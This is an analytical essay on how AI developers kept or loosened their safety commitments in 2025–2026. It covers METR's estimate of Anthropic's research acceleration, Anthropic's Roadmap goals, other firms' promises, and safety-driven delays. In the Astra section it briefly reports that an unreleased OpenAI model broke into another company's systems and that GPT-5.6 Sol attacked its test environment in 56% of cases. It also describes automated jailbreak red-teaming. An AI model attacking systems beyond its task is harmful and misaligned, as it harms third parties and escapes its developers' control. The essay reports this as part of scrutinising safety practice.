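METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR also thought that the public report understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

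#### METR's estimate

METR also made its own estimate, using internal records and about fifteen interviews at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

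The main published evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how much the result depends on the analysis:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
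| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The choice of models matters for the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that looking only at Anthropic's released models could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Outsiders who test only released models could therefore miss that a threshold had been crossed while the company was already using the next model in its research.

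METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This matters because the policy also compares the current pace with what Anthropic would expect without AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2. The current pace is 1.67 times that, and would need to reach 2.4 to be double.

On this reading, METR's central figures don't show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. But the policy also requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, which suggests a more lenient test of the cause. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Even a definition with several numerical conditions can leave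 room for disagreement about a result near the threshold.

Cotra also explains why staff may feel a much larger effect than the one the threshold measures. Researchers' work is only one input to progress, alongside computing power for training and experiments. Under her assumptions, AI would have to speed up researchers' work by a factor of about four to nine at first, and perhaps ten by now, to double the overall pace of progress. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about twelve. A company could therefore choose a measure that makes its models look far above a threshold or just below it, which is why the policy states that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough.

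Readers can't check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, who oversees the policy at Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the AI R&D abilities of publicly available models are also becoming harder to measure.

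#### The two statements of November 2026

Anthropic said in its 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, the company said it had determined that "we have met this threshold". Zinner explains that both can be true because the system card concerns one model, while the filing concerns the company's research as a whole.

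The policy applies if Anthropic either observes a doubling or expects one. If its released models implied that progress was 1.8 times as fast as before, but its forecasts for the next generation implied 2.3, the company would meet the threshold because of the forecasts alone. The filing gave this kind of reason, saying that the determination rested on expected models and the overall rate of progress, not on what Anthropic had observed from current models.

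The threshold is more cautious because it counts expectations. Benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof of a doubling will act late. In an October filing, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in a filing on 2 November it added that this had already happened. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models.

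The declaration is evidence against the idea that Anthropic wrote a threshold it could always avoid, because the company could have pointed to the system card and waited for more data instead. But it may have had other reasons to make the declaration, since a company selling shares can face legal action for misleading investors about a known risk.

Crossing the threshold also has milder consequences than it would under a rule requiring a pause. Anthropic's plans include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but any duty to delay still depends on the appendix on competitors.

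### Treating a threshold as crossed

A developer can also mistakenly apply safeguards to a model that doesn't need them. Anthropic may have done so with Claude Opus 4, since it never established that the model had crossed the threshold. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the agent met that definition.

Installing safeguards can be sensible even when the model is probably harmless. Suppose safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss if the model is dangerous. They are worth installing whenever the chance of danger exceeds 2%, so a developer that follows this rule will often put safeguards on harmless models. If the only adequate precaution were a pause costing $40 million, the chance of danger would have to exceed 80% to justify it. A developer could therefore reasonably demand much stronger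 evidence before pausing than before turning on a classifier.

Unnecessary safeguards have drawbacks. Classifiers can block legitimate questions from scientists, and they use computing power. Repeated precautionary decisions also make the threshold less informative, because outsiders can't tell whether a developer found danger or had no tests left that could rule it out. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to pay for a trial that might settle whether the danger is real.

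A developer that acts on uncertain evidence at one threshold may not do so at thresholds where the consequences are more severe. Anthropic had spent months preparing the ASL-3 safeguards when it applied them to Claude Opus 4, so it could be cautious without pausing. Crossing a higher threshold in its old policy might have required a long pause, which explains the pressure that Karnofsky described.

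## Dated promises and whether they were kept

Dated goals should leave a clearer record than thresholds do, because outsiders can usually see whether a company published a document by 1 July, while they can argue for years about whether a model gives novices "significant" help. The fullest record is for Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals introduced with version 3.0 of its scaling policy, but the share of promises kept still depends heavily on how one counts them.

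### Anthropic's goals and their outcomes

Anthropic set eight goals in February 2026, and five have since closed. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the original wording of those five beside the company's account of what happened. One of them, to start some long-term security projects, led in April to two more specific goals, which the table also includes.

| Goal | Due | Stated confidence | Outcome |
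|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Two under way by 2 April |
| Finish an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished 29 March |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None stated | Declared fulfilled 8 July |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate, but high for some parts | Retired 19 October, with parts done less fully than planned |
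| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Met 6 October 2026 |
| First phase of a mock high-security workplace (set in April) | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | None stated | "Broadly achieved" |
| Prototype for verifying which model produced an output (set in April) | 30 September 2026 | None stated | Built |

The other three February goals are not yet due. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, and to be close to recording and analysing all its important AI development work. By 1 July 2027, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of security improvements.

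Anthropic's statements of confidence are valuable because companies seldom reveal what they expected when they set a target. Anthropic said it was highly confident of meeting its first two goals, which makes them beatable targets. It was less confident about finding jailbreaks, which it called a research problem where progress might be hard to predict.

Anthropic clearly met three of the four February goals for which it stated its confidence. If "highly confident" means a 95% chance and "moderate confidence" means 65%, a company with two goals of each kind would meet about three of them on average, and all four 38% of the time. Anthropic's result is consistent with honest statements of confidence, but four goals are too few to rule out many other explanations.

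### Starts, reports and plans

Four of the seven goals in the table required only a start, a report or a plan. To meet the first, Anthropic had to choose at least one project, begin it and set further goals. It had already named seven candidates, but could also choose a project not on that list. It added that each project should answer its main open questions within six months, which was harder than starting one.

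The report on data retention concerned customers whose conversations Anthropic agrees not to keep, which protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. In the goal's opening description, Anthropic promised both an analysis and new goals based on it. The detailed text below was easier to satisfy because it allowed Anthropic either to publish a new goal within six weeks of finishing the report or to announce in that time that it would not. On 5 May, before the six weeks were up, Anthropic announced that it would not publish a new goal.

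Anthropic said that it had begun a major project on data retention for some future models, and that other internal processes would keep the project moving. This is reasonable. The company describes the Roadmap as a "forcing function", meaning that a public goal makes departments cooperate when they otherwise might not, and a project that is already under way may not need one. But outsiders now have no date to check the project against, and they can't read the report either.

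To meet its policy goal, Anthropic (2026) published an Advanced AI Framework, which recommends legal duties for frontier developers, such as testing and outside evaluation, along with public investment in resilience to attacks. The document is dated June, so Anthropic probably met the 1 July deadline, although it didn't declare the goal fulfilled until a week later.

The framework may not contain everything Anthropic had promised. The goal described tiers of rules, the highest of which might resemble nuclear energy regulation, while the framework covers what governments should do in the near term. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the framework concentrates on stopping the deployment of dangerous systems and that governments may also need to target the pace of development.

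It then set a goal to address this by publishing either a proposal or an explanation of why it had decided against one by 15 January 2027. Like the follow-up on data retention, this goal is almost impossible to fail, though the company must still explain itself. A firmer goal is to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies.

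In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz responded to the policy goal by asking, "We don't have one yet?" He found some good details in the Roadmap but thought most of it was very high-level. He also objected that Anthropic calls its targets "public goals" rather than commitments, and wondered whether it did so to avoid breaking the California and New York laws on safety frameworks.

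### The security projects

The mock workplace was meant to show how Anthropic's staff would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, very limited remote connections and matching physical controls. The first phase, an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September. This is consistent with the earlier model of a promised date, in which changing a date hurts a company less than missing one.

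Anthropic said it had moved the resources to its broader list of security improvements, where it expected them to do more good. It had warned in April that it might lower the project's priority. Outsiders can't tell whether the first phase would have been ready on 15 May without the move. Either way, the wider goal isn't due until July 2027, so Anthropic postponed work that outsiders could have checked within days in favour of work they can't check for more than a year.

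In October, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It reported that it had made the inventory and had gone beyond the first phase by building prototype environments and running real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had not concentrated on physical controls, which were part of the overall project but not of the first phase. Anthropic's account omits the analysis of timelines, which was part of the first phase.

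Anthropic does not seem to have used the delay to quietly drop the project. In May, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

The second project dealt with attackers who might secretly alter or replace a model. Anthropic wanted to attach a kind of signature to each output to prove which set of weights had produced it. It built a prototype that works on its production systems and extended signing to all internal traffic, where it has caught one harmless fault. It now calls the method "inference verification" instead of the narrower "provable inference", because it thinks several approaches can give the same assurance. Outsiders can examine some of this work in a research post linked from Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page.

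### The constitution goal

Claude's constitution is a public document that describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. Anthropic did better on some parts of the goal than on others.

| Promised work | Result reported in October |
|---|---|
| Keep the public text up to date | Done |
| Assess models' behaviour against the constitution | Done for all assessed models |
| Use interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) in the assessments | Done in all recent system cards |
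| "Thoroughly" test the company's own arguments that its models are aligned | Done, but less extensively than intended |
| Review a representative sample of training data and rewards | Done at first, then no longer routine |

Anthropic stopped the regular reviews of training data because they found nothing that its existing checks had missed, and a later review also found nothing. If that is right, continuing them would have met the wording of the commitment without making Claude much safer. But the company had promised a systematic process, and future reviews may still find a problem.

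Anthropic's confidence statements were least accurate for the assessments. It had expressed high confidence in the parts that didn't involve interpretability and only moderate confidence in those that did. It delivered the interpretability work but fell short on testing its arguments, which it had expected to be easier. A developer that deliberately set easy targets would probably not have made this mistake.

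Anthropic had already loosened one part of the goal in July. The original goal was to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change. Now the 90 days start when the company deploys a model trained on the new version. If Anthropic changed the constitution on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 April, its deadline would move from 1 April to 30 June. The company called this a clarification, but it gives Anthropic more time. The new rule has some logic, since the public would learn little about Claude from a draft that no deployed model was trained on.

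The goal expired on 1 October, and Anthropic announced on 19 October that it was retiring the goal. It kept the 90-day rule and said it would think further about which alignment goals are most effective. Until Anthropic publishes new ones, the Roadmap has no other dated goal under alignment, although the policy still lists systematic alignment assessments among the company's plans.

### The red-teaming goal

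Anthropic runs a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. The company set out to build an internal method at least as good as all the participants combined, and it built an automated system. It compared this system with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September, using eight forbidden questions and three generations of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons.

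In 24 comparisons with the best human entry, the automated system won 23 and tied one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

The comparison behind this apparently decisive result was slightly narrower than the goal. Anthropic had promised a method focused on chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison covers only biological ones. Beating the best entry on each question also doesn't show that the system matched everything the participants found, because a hundred people may discover many different weaknesses while one system repeatedly exploits a few. Anthropic judged its findings more substantial overall, which was the test it had set, and plans to publish more details.

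Anthropic finished 87 days early, but the target may have looked hard when the company set it. The company had stated only moderate confidence, and the work depended on automation at a time when models were improving quickly, so the target could have turned out to be easier than expected.

### Scoring the record

Under a strict rule, a goal counts as kept only if Anthropic did all the main work it first described by the date it first gave. Under a lenient rule, a goal counts as kept if Anthropic did most of the work by the original date or a revised one. If only the announcement came late, the work is presumed to have been done on time under both rules.

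| Goals counted | Kept under the strict rule | Kept under the lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 5 (71%) | 7 (100%) |
| The five set in February | 4 (80%) | 5 (100%) |
| The four that asked for a start, a report or a plan | 3 (75%) | 4 (100%) |
| The three that asked for a working system or process | 2 (67%) | 3 (100%) |

Under the strict rule, the mock workplace fails because it was postponed, and the constitution goal fails because parts of it were unfinished. Both pass under the lenient rule, which is more generous than Anthropic's own assessment, since the company retired the constitution goal without calling it complete.

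Anthropic reported that the security projects were under way "by April 2nd", one day after the deadline, and that it had completed the policy goal by 8 July. A hostile scorer who took these dates literally, and also failed the red-teaming goal for leaving out chemical weapons, would count only two of the seven goals as kept, or 29%. Anyone who quotes a single percentage for Anthropic's record therefore needs to explain how they scored the goals.

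Anthropic met its easier goals only slightly more often than its harder ones, and there are too few cases for the difference to be meaningful. These percentages also don't measure slack, which depends on what Anthropic privately expected when it set each goal.

### What the archive makes possible

The policy requires Anthropic to keep past Roadmaps online, and the company logs changes with their dates and usually its reasons. Outsiders can therefore see that it loosened the rule about updating the constitution and that it moved a deadline ten days before it fell due. If Anthropic had published only a list of its open goals, a reader in November would have found three of the February goals, all with future dates, and no record of how the other five turned out.

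The log can also help show that an apparent postponement was a correction. From May until late July, the Roadmap gave 15 September as the deadline for the mock workplace, according to a copy kept by Anthropic (2026). The company then changed the date to 30 September, which could be mistaken for a second postponement. Anthropic says the earlier date was a typing error, and the log from 5 May supports this explanation because it already gives 30 September.

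Anthropic has promised to "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious merely because it can't carry them out. Readers can use the archive to judge whether it has kept this promise. The company postponed one goal, loosened and then retired another, and declined to set a new one on data retention. It also set two new policy goals and added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms to its list of security improvements. These changes are more mixed than those to Anthropic's promises to pause, which mostly went in one direction.

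Anthropic writes the account of its own results, and it redacts parts of the Roadmap to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees can read the full version, so someone is more likely to notice if the company misdescribes an outcome, but outsiders would depend on that person to speak up.

The fixed dates may also matter less than the speed of AI progress. In February, Anthropic thought its models might be able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have accomplished most of its goals by then. On 10 November 2026, it declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on the models it expected to build. It had retired its alignment goal, and its goals for automated investigations and for monitoring AI development were still open. Those two are due in January, and Anthropic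 could meet both deadlines but still finish later than it needed to.

### Promises by other developers

No other developer has published a comparable list of goals with an archive of results, but several have made individual promises with dates. How well most of these were kept also depends on how one reads them.

| Promise | Harsher reading | Kinder reading |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks from 20 companies by February 2025 | At most 8 kept it | 12 kept it |
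| xAI's final framework by 10 May 2025 | 102 days late | 102 days late |
| Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 days late | 62 days early |
| A fifth of OpenAI's secured computing power for superalignment | Broken by May 2024 | Not due until July 2027 |

#### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs that month. They may have published so close to the deadline because it made them finish work they would otherwise have put off, or because they found the task easy and left it late. The first explanation seems more likely for companies that had never published a framework.

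METR's list had reached twelve companies by March 2025. The commitments also called for thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, but the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA lack them. xAI's document was only a draft. Leaving out these four companies reduces the count to eight.

The eight signatories that published nothing included IBM, Samsung, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Some of them could argue that they have little to put in a framework because they don't build frontier models, but this was also true when they signed. The signatories had received favourable publicity at the Seoul summit, and those that never published a framework faced no formal penalty.

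#### xAI's final framework

xAI published its draft on 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened, and said it planned to release an updated version within three months. That made the final version due on 10 May. TechCrunch reported a few days afterwards that the date had passed without any acknowledgement on xAI's official channels. The company published the framework on 20 August, so a task it had expected to finish in three months took more than six.

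This is the simplest of the four cases, because xAI itself named the document and the period, and nobody disputes when the framework appeared. A company that wanted a target it could easily meet would have promised a later date or none. xAI may have been too optimistic, or it may have cared more about having something to present in Paris than about meeting the May deadline.

Because of the delay, xAI had no final safety policy in force when it released Grok 4, its most capable model, on 9 July. The final framework was two months overdue by then, and xAI had written that the draft would apply to future models not yet in development. As with the Seoul deadline, xAI kept its promise to publish something, but the August text was weaker than the draft in several places.

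#### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google tied its promise to model releases instead of a calendar date. Under the White House commitments of July 2023, it agreed to publish a report with each significant new model, covering the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a report and published a short model card on 16 April.

Google told TechCrunch that the March version was an experimental release and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. That happened on 17 June, so by this standard the model card was two months early. But within days of the March release, anyone could use the model for free in Google's app. The label "experimental" makes little difference if a report is meant to tell people about a model's risks before they use it.

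The first model card also contained few details, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology criticised. Google later published a fuller technical report. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers had examined the model.

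Google relied on its own definition of a release, without any change to the text of this promise. A developer that decides when a model stops being experimental can also decide when the model's report is due, much as a company can judge that a model hasn't quite crossed a threshold.

#### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, and Jan Leike led the team.

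Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power and that it had never come close to receiving the promised fifth. After Leike left, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

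That summer, after US senators asked about the pledge, OpenAI said it was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company. It also said it had never meant the pledge for a single team. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute. But the 2023 pledge was for controlling superintelligent systems, while "safety" can also include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI would have to do anyway.

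The amount of computing power promised is even less clear than its purpose. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and its total then tripled every year. A fifth of the original amount is 20 units, which would be 6.7% of the total after one year and 2.2% after two. A fifth of the current total would be 60 units after one year and 180 after two. The 2024 wording could therefore mean much more computing power, even though it is looser about what counts. OpenAI's statements that summer gave no figures that outsiders could use to check either version.

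The pledge looks more like a promise that brings an immediate benefit than a target chosen because it was easy to beat. OpenAI was recruiting researchers for the new team in the same announcement. A company that wanted to be sure of success would also be unlikely to promise such a large share of a resource that all its teams were competing for. The four-year period ends in July 2027, but the team that many people thought the promise was for lasted less than a year.

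## Cases in which a safety limit delayed a company

If AI companies set only limits they could easily meet, those limits would never disrupt their plans. On three occasions between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic or OpenAI visibly gave something up for safety. These cases weaken the suspicion that companies set themselves easy targets, but only if a written rule caused the sacrifice and the company could not have avoided the rule by rewording it.

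### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not confirmed that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 weapons threshold, but its policy still required the safeguards. Under that policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough from it.

The policy left the decision to Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They could have decided differently, because Claude Opus 4 had scored below Anthropic's own threshold in the trial with human participants, and an outsider would have struggled to prove that this score did not justify a different decision.

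Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards took up many teams' time, and the classifiers remain a burden for as long as the model is in service. But the company had prepared for months, and there is no sign that the release came late. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security requirements, though it accepted the rest of the standard.

### OpenAI's Astra model

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 was more disruptive. It had two separate causes. During a test that summer, one of the company's unreleased models broke into another company's systems. Then, on 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a different model, had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, thought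 this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own model could do.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did | Work on hold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Its largest planned training run and many smaller jobs |
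| 28 August | Restarted the large run | Some smaller experimental runs |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient | Some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra | – |

The two-week pause is limited evidence that the framework slowed OpenAI, because a company whose model has just attacked someone else's computers has good reason to stop and check its security, whatever its framework requires. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the break-in and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused the training after the break-in to strengthen its training systems. However, OpenAI told Axios that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. The restrictions of 7 August are more clearly a result of the threshold.

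#### What the framework required

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, if a model is Critical for cyberattacks, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time that the company had not yet worked out its response to such a model. Sixteen months later it still had not, and it did not promise a rewrite until after the Astra finding.

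On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had written the missing standard. It paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. In its defence, on 7 August OpenAI had so far determined only that Astra might be Critical. The controls it listed that day, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection of the model's weights, could also count as the missing standard.

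The second defence exposes a weakness in the rule. If OpenAI can end a halt by specifying a standard, and can choose how demanding the standard is, it can make the halt as long or as short as it likes. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. The framework did require OpenAI to add safeguards during development, but it let the company decide how much work to stop and for how long.

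Under the framework, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI said it would have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, but the framework gives outside testers no vote on whether to release a model.

#### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI said that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The most concrete figure is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Those models use only part of OpenAI's computing power, so the increase in the total is smaller than the "fifth of the machine" that Constantin described. If they used 30% of the total, monitoring would add about 6% to it.

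Astra's delay is harder to measure. OpenAI started the release 27 days after its first announcement. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the release would proceed in phases, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that paying users would get the model over the following week. Some of the 27 days would have passed anyway while OpenAI finished and tested the model, and an outsider would need to know the original launch date to work out how many were due to the delay. The large training run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back may have delayed those versions but not this one.

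At first, OpenAI also let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. It warned other customers that its checks might interrupt legitimate tasks.

OpenAI used at least some of the delay to improve the safeguards. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, models could try to solve very hard tasks or attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and some of the improvement probably came from training it had planned before August.

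#### Whether OpenAI could have avoided the delay

OpenAI acted on preliminary results within a day, though its framework would have let it avoid the Critical label without rewriting the definition. The framework lets the company use "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and order further research when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI could have continued to treat Astra as High for the several weeks that such research took.

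The slowdown is the best evidence in the case that OpenAI took its threshold seriously. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who presented it as something the company had always said it would do if a model's abilities advanced faster than the work on safety. But the break-in had made a lenient reading of the threshold much harder to defend in public. The Critical label also has some commercial value, since customers who defend computer systems can take it as a sign that Astra is unusually good at finding flaws.

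Axios also reported that Anthropic had reached the opposite conclusion about its own models. On 14 August, a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks. News reports differed on what the company had delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that it was the release of Anthropic's latest model, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that it was the training of the next one.

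Amodei's essay shows that the second account is right. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei writes that Anthropic had "delayed the pretraining of our next model" and moved its start from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. The confusion probably arose because Amodei also writes that Anthropic had separately postponed the release of some new models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another model, both recently.

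Amodei said the six-week delay happened because Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He said no security or safety incident caused the delay.

#### No rule required it

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and its current policy requires delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. But Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research, but this didn't require a pause. Amodei describes the company's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral" and hopes to formalise them over time.

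Anthropic could have started pretraining in November without breaking or rewording any published promise. The delay is therefore better evidence of willingness to wait than the other two cases, but it is not evidence that the company's thresholds work.

The company had other reasons to act. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had called on developers to slow down, so continuing at full speed would have looked inconsistent. His second essay also proposed legislation, less than a month after midterm elections in which, Johnson reports, many voters had turned against AI. A company that wants to influence a new law gets much of the credit for a delay as soon as it announces it.

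#### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on making its models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in the preceding months, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). However, Rojas notes from the essay's footnotes that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and that Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

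A six-week delay uses up half of a company's lead if its rivals are only three months behind. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as it was a year earlier, as METR estimated, a six-week delay could also lose it as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company was listed. Share prices move for many reasons, so a single day's trading can't show that investors welcomed the delay. But the rise gives other companies little reason to fear that a short pause will hurt their share price.

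A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The company had released two new models on 9 November, so a gap before the next big run would not have been surprising. Another commenter replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. The staff moves are harder to explain as part of a normal cycle, although a company can reverse them.

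Outsiders won't learn much from the date pretraining starts, because Anthropic is judging its own progress. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied" with that progress by January. If pretraining starts in January, Anthropic may have met a demanding standard or settled for the progress it had made.

Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research into more capable ones, but in the essay Amodei recommends that the law require at least 60. As with the two columns in its scaling policy, Anthropic commits to much less on its own than it would accept if its competitors had to do the same.

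Amodei argues that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead to stay true to its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less positive. He thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances dictate its choices in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### A limit that binds and a choice made at the time

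A safety limit binds if the company would have gone ahead without it. Suppose delaying a model would lose a company 30 in business, and its leaders value the added safety and goodwill at 20. Without a limit, they go ahead. If breaking a written limit would lose them 15, they delay because of it. But if they can reword the limit beforehand and lose only 5, they reword it and go ahead. Leaders who value the safety and goodwill at 40 delay with or without a limit.

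Outsiders cannot tell whether a safety rule delayed a company or the company would have stopped anyway. Anthropic's policy pointed clearly towards stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, but the company had them ready and might have used them without the policy. The warning about Astra came from OpenAI's framework, but the company's leaders decided how to respond. In November 2026, Anthropic's leaders simply thought the delay was worthwhile.

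That last case gives supporters of flexible policies some encouragement, because Anthropic delayed a model at a time and for a purpose it chose, nine months after giving up a rigid promise to pause. But such a choice lasts only while the company's leaders still agree with it. A competitor deciding whether to slow down too would want to know what Anthropic will do in March, and it can't learn that from a voluntary delay.

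These three cases also can't show how often companies put safety first, because companies announce delays but rarely disclose that they considered one and decided against it. A clearer test would be a case in which a company's leaders wanted to go ahead, could not easily change the rule, and stopped. None of these three clearly meets that description.

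## Ways to design commitments that resist easy targets

A company can make a target easy by setting it low, lowering it later, testing gently or grading generously. No single design blocks all four, and blocking one can make another more tempting. For example, a company that can no longer grade itself has more reason to set the target low.

### Publishing how hard a goal is

A company can hide slack in a target only while outsiders don't know what it expected to achieve. With each goal, it could therefore publish a baseline of what it has already done and would do anyway, along with its estimated probability of success. In the example of an audit promised six weeks later than the engineers expected to finish it, the company would have had to print "98%" beside the date, and few readers would have called the goal ambitious.

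The company could publish a forecast of 60% instead. To discourage this, outsiders can score its forecasts once they know the results. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the company met the goal, 0 if it missed). Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the company meets the goal and 0.81 if it misses.

Suppose the company believes its chance of success is p and publishes q. Its expected score is:

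p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

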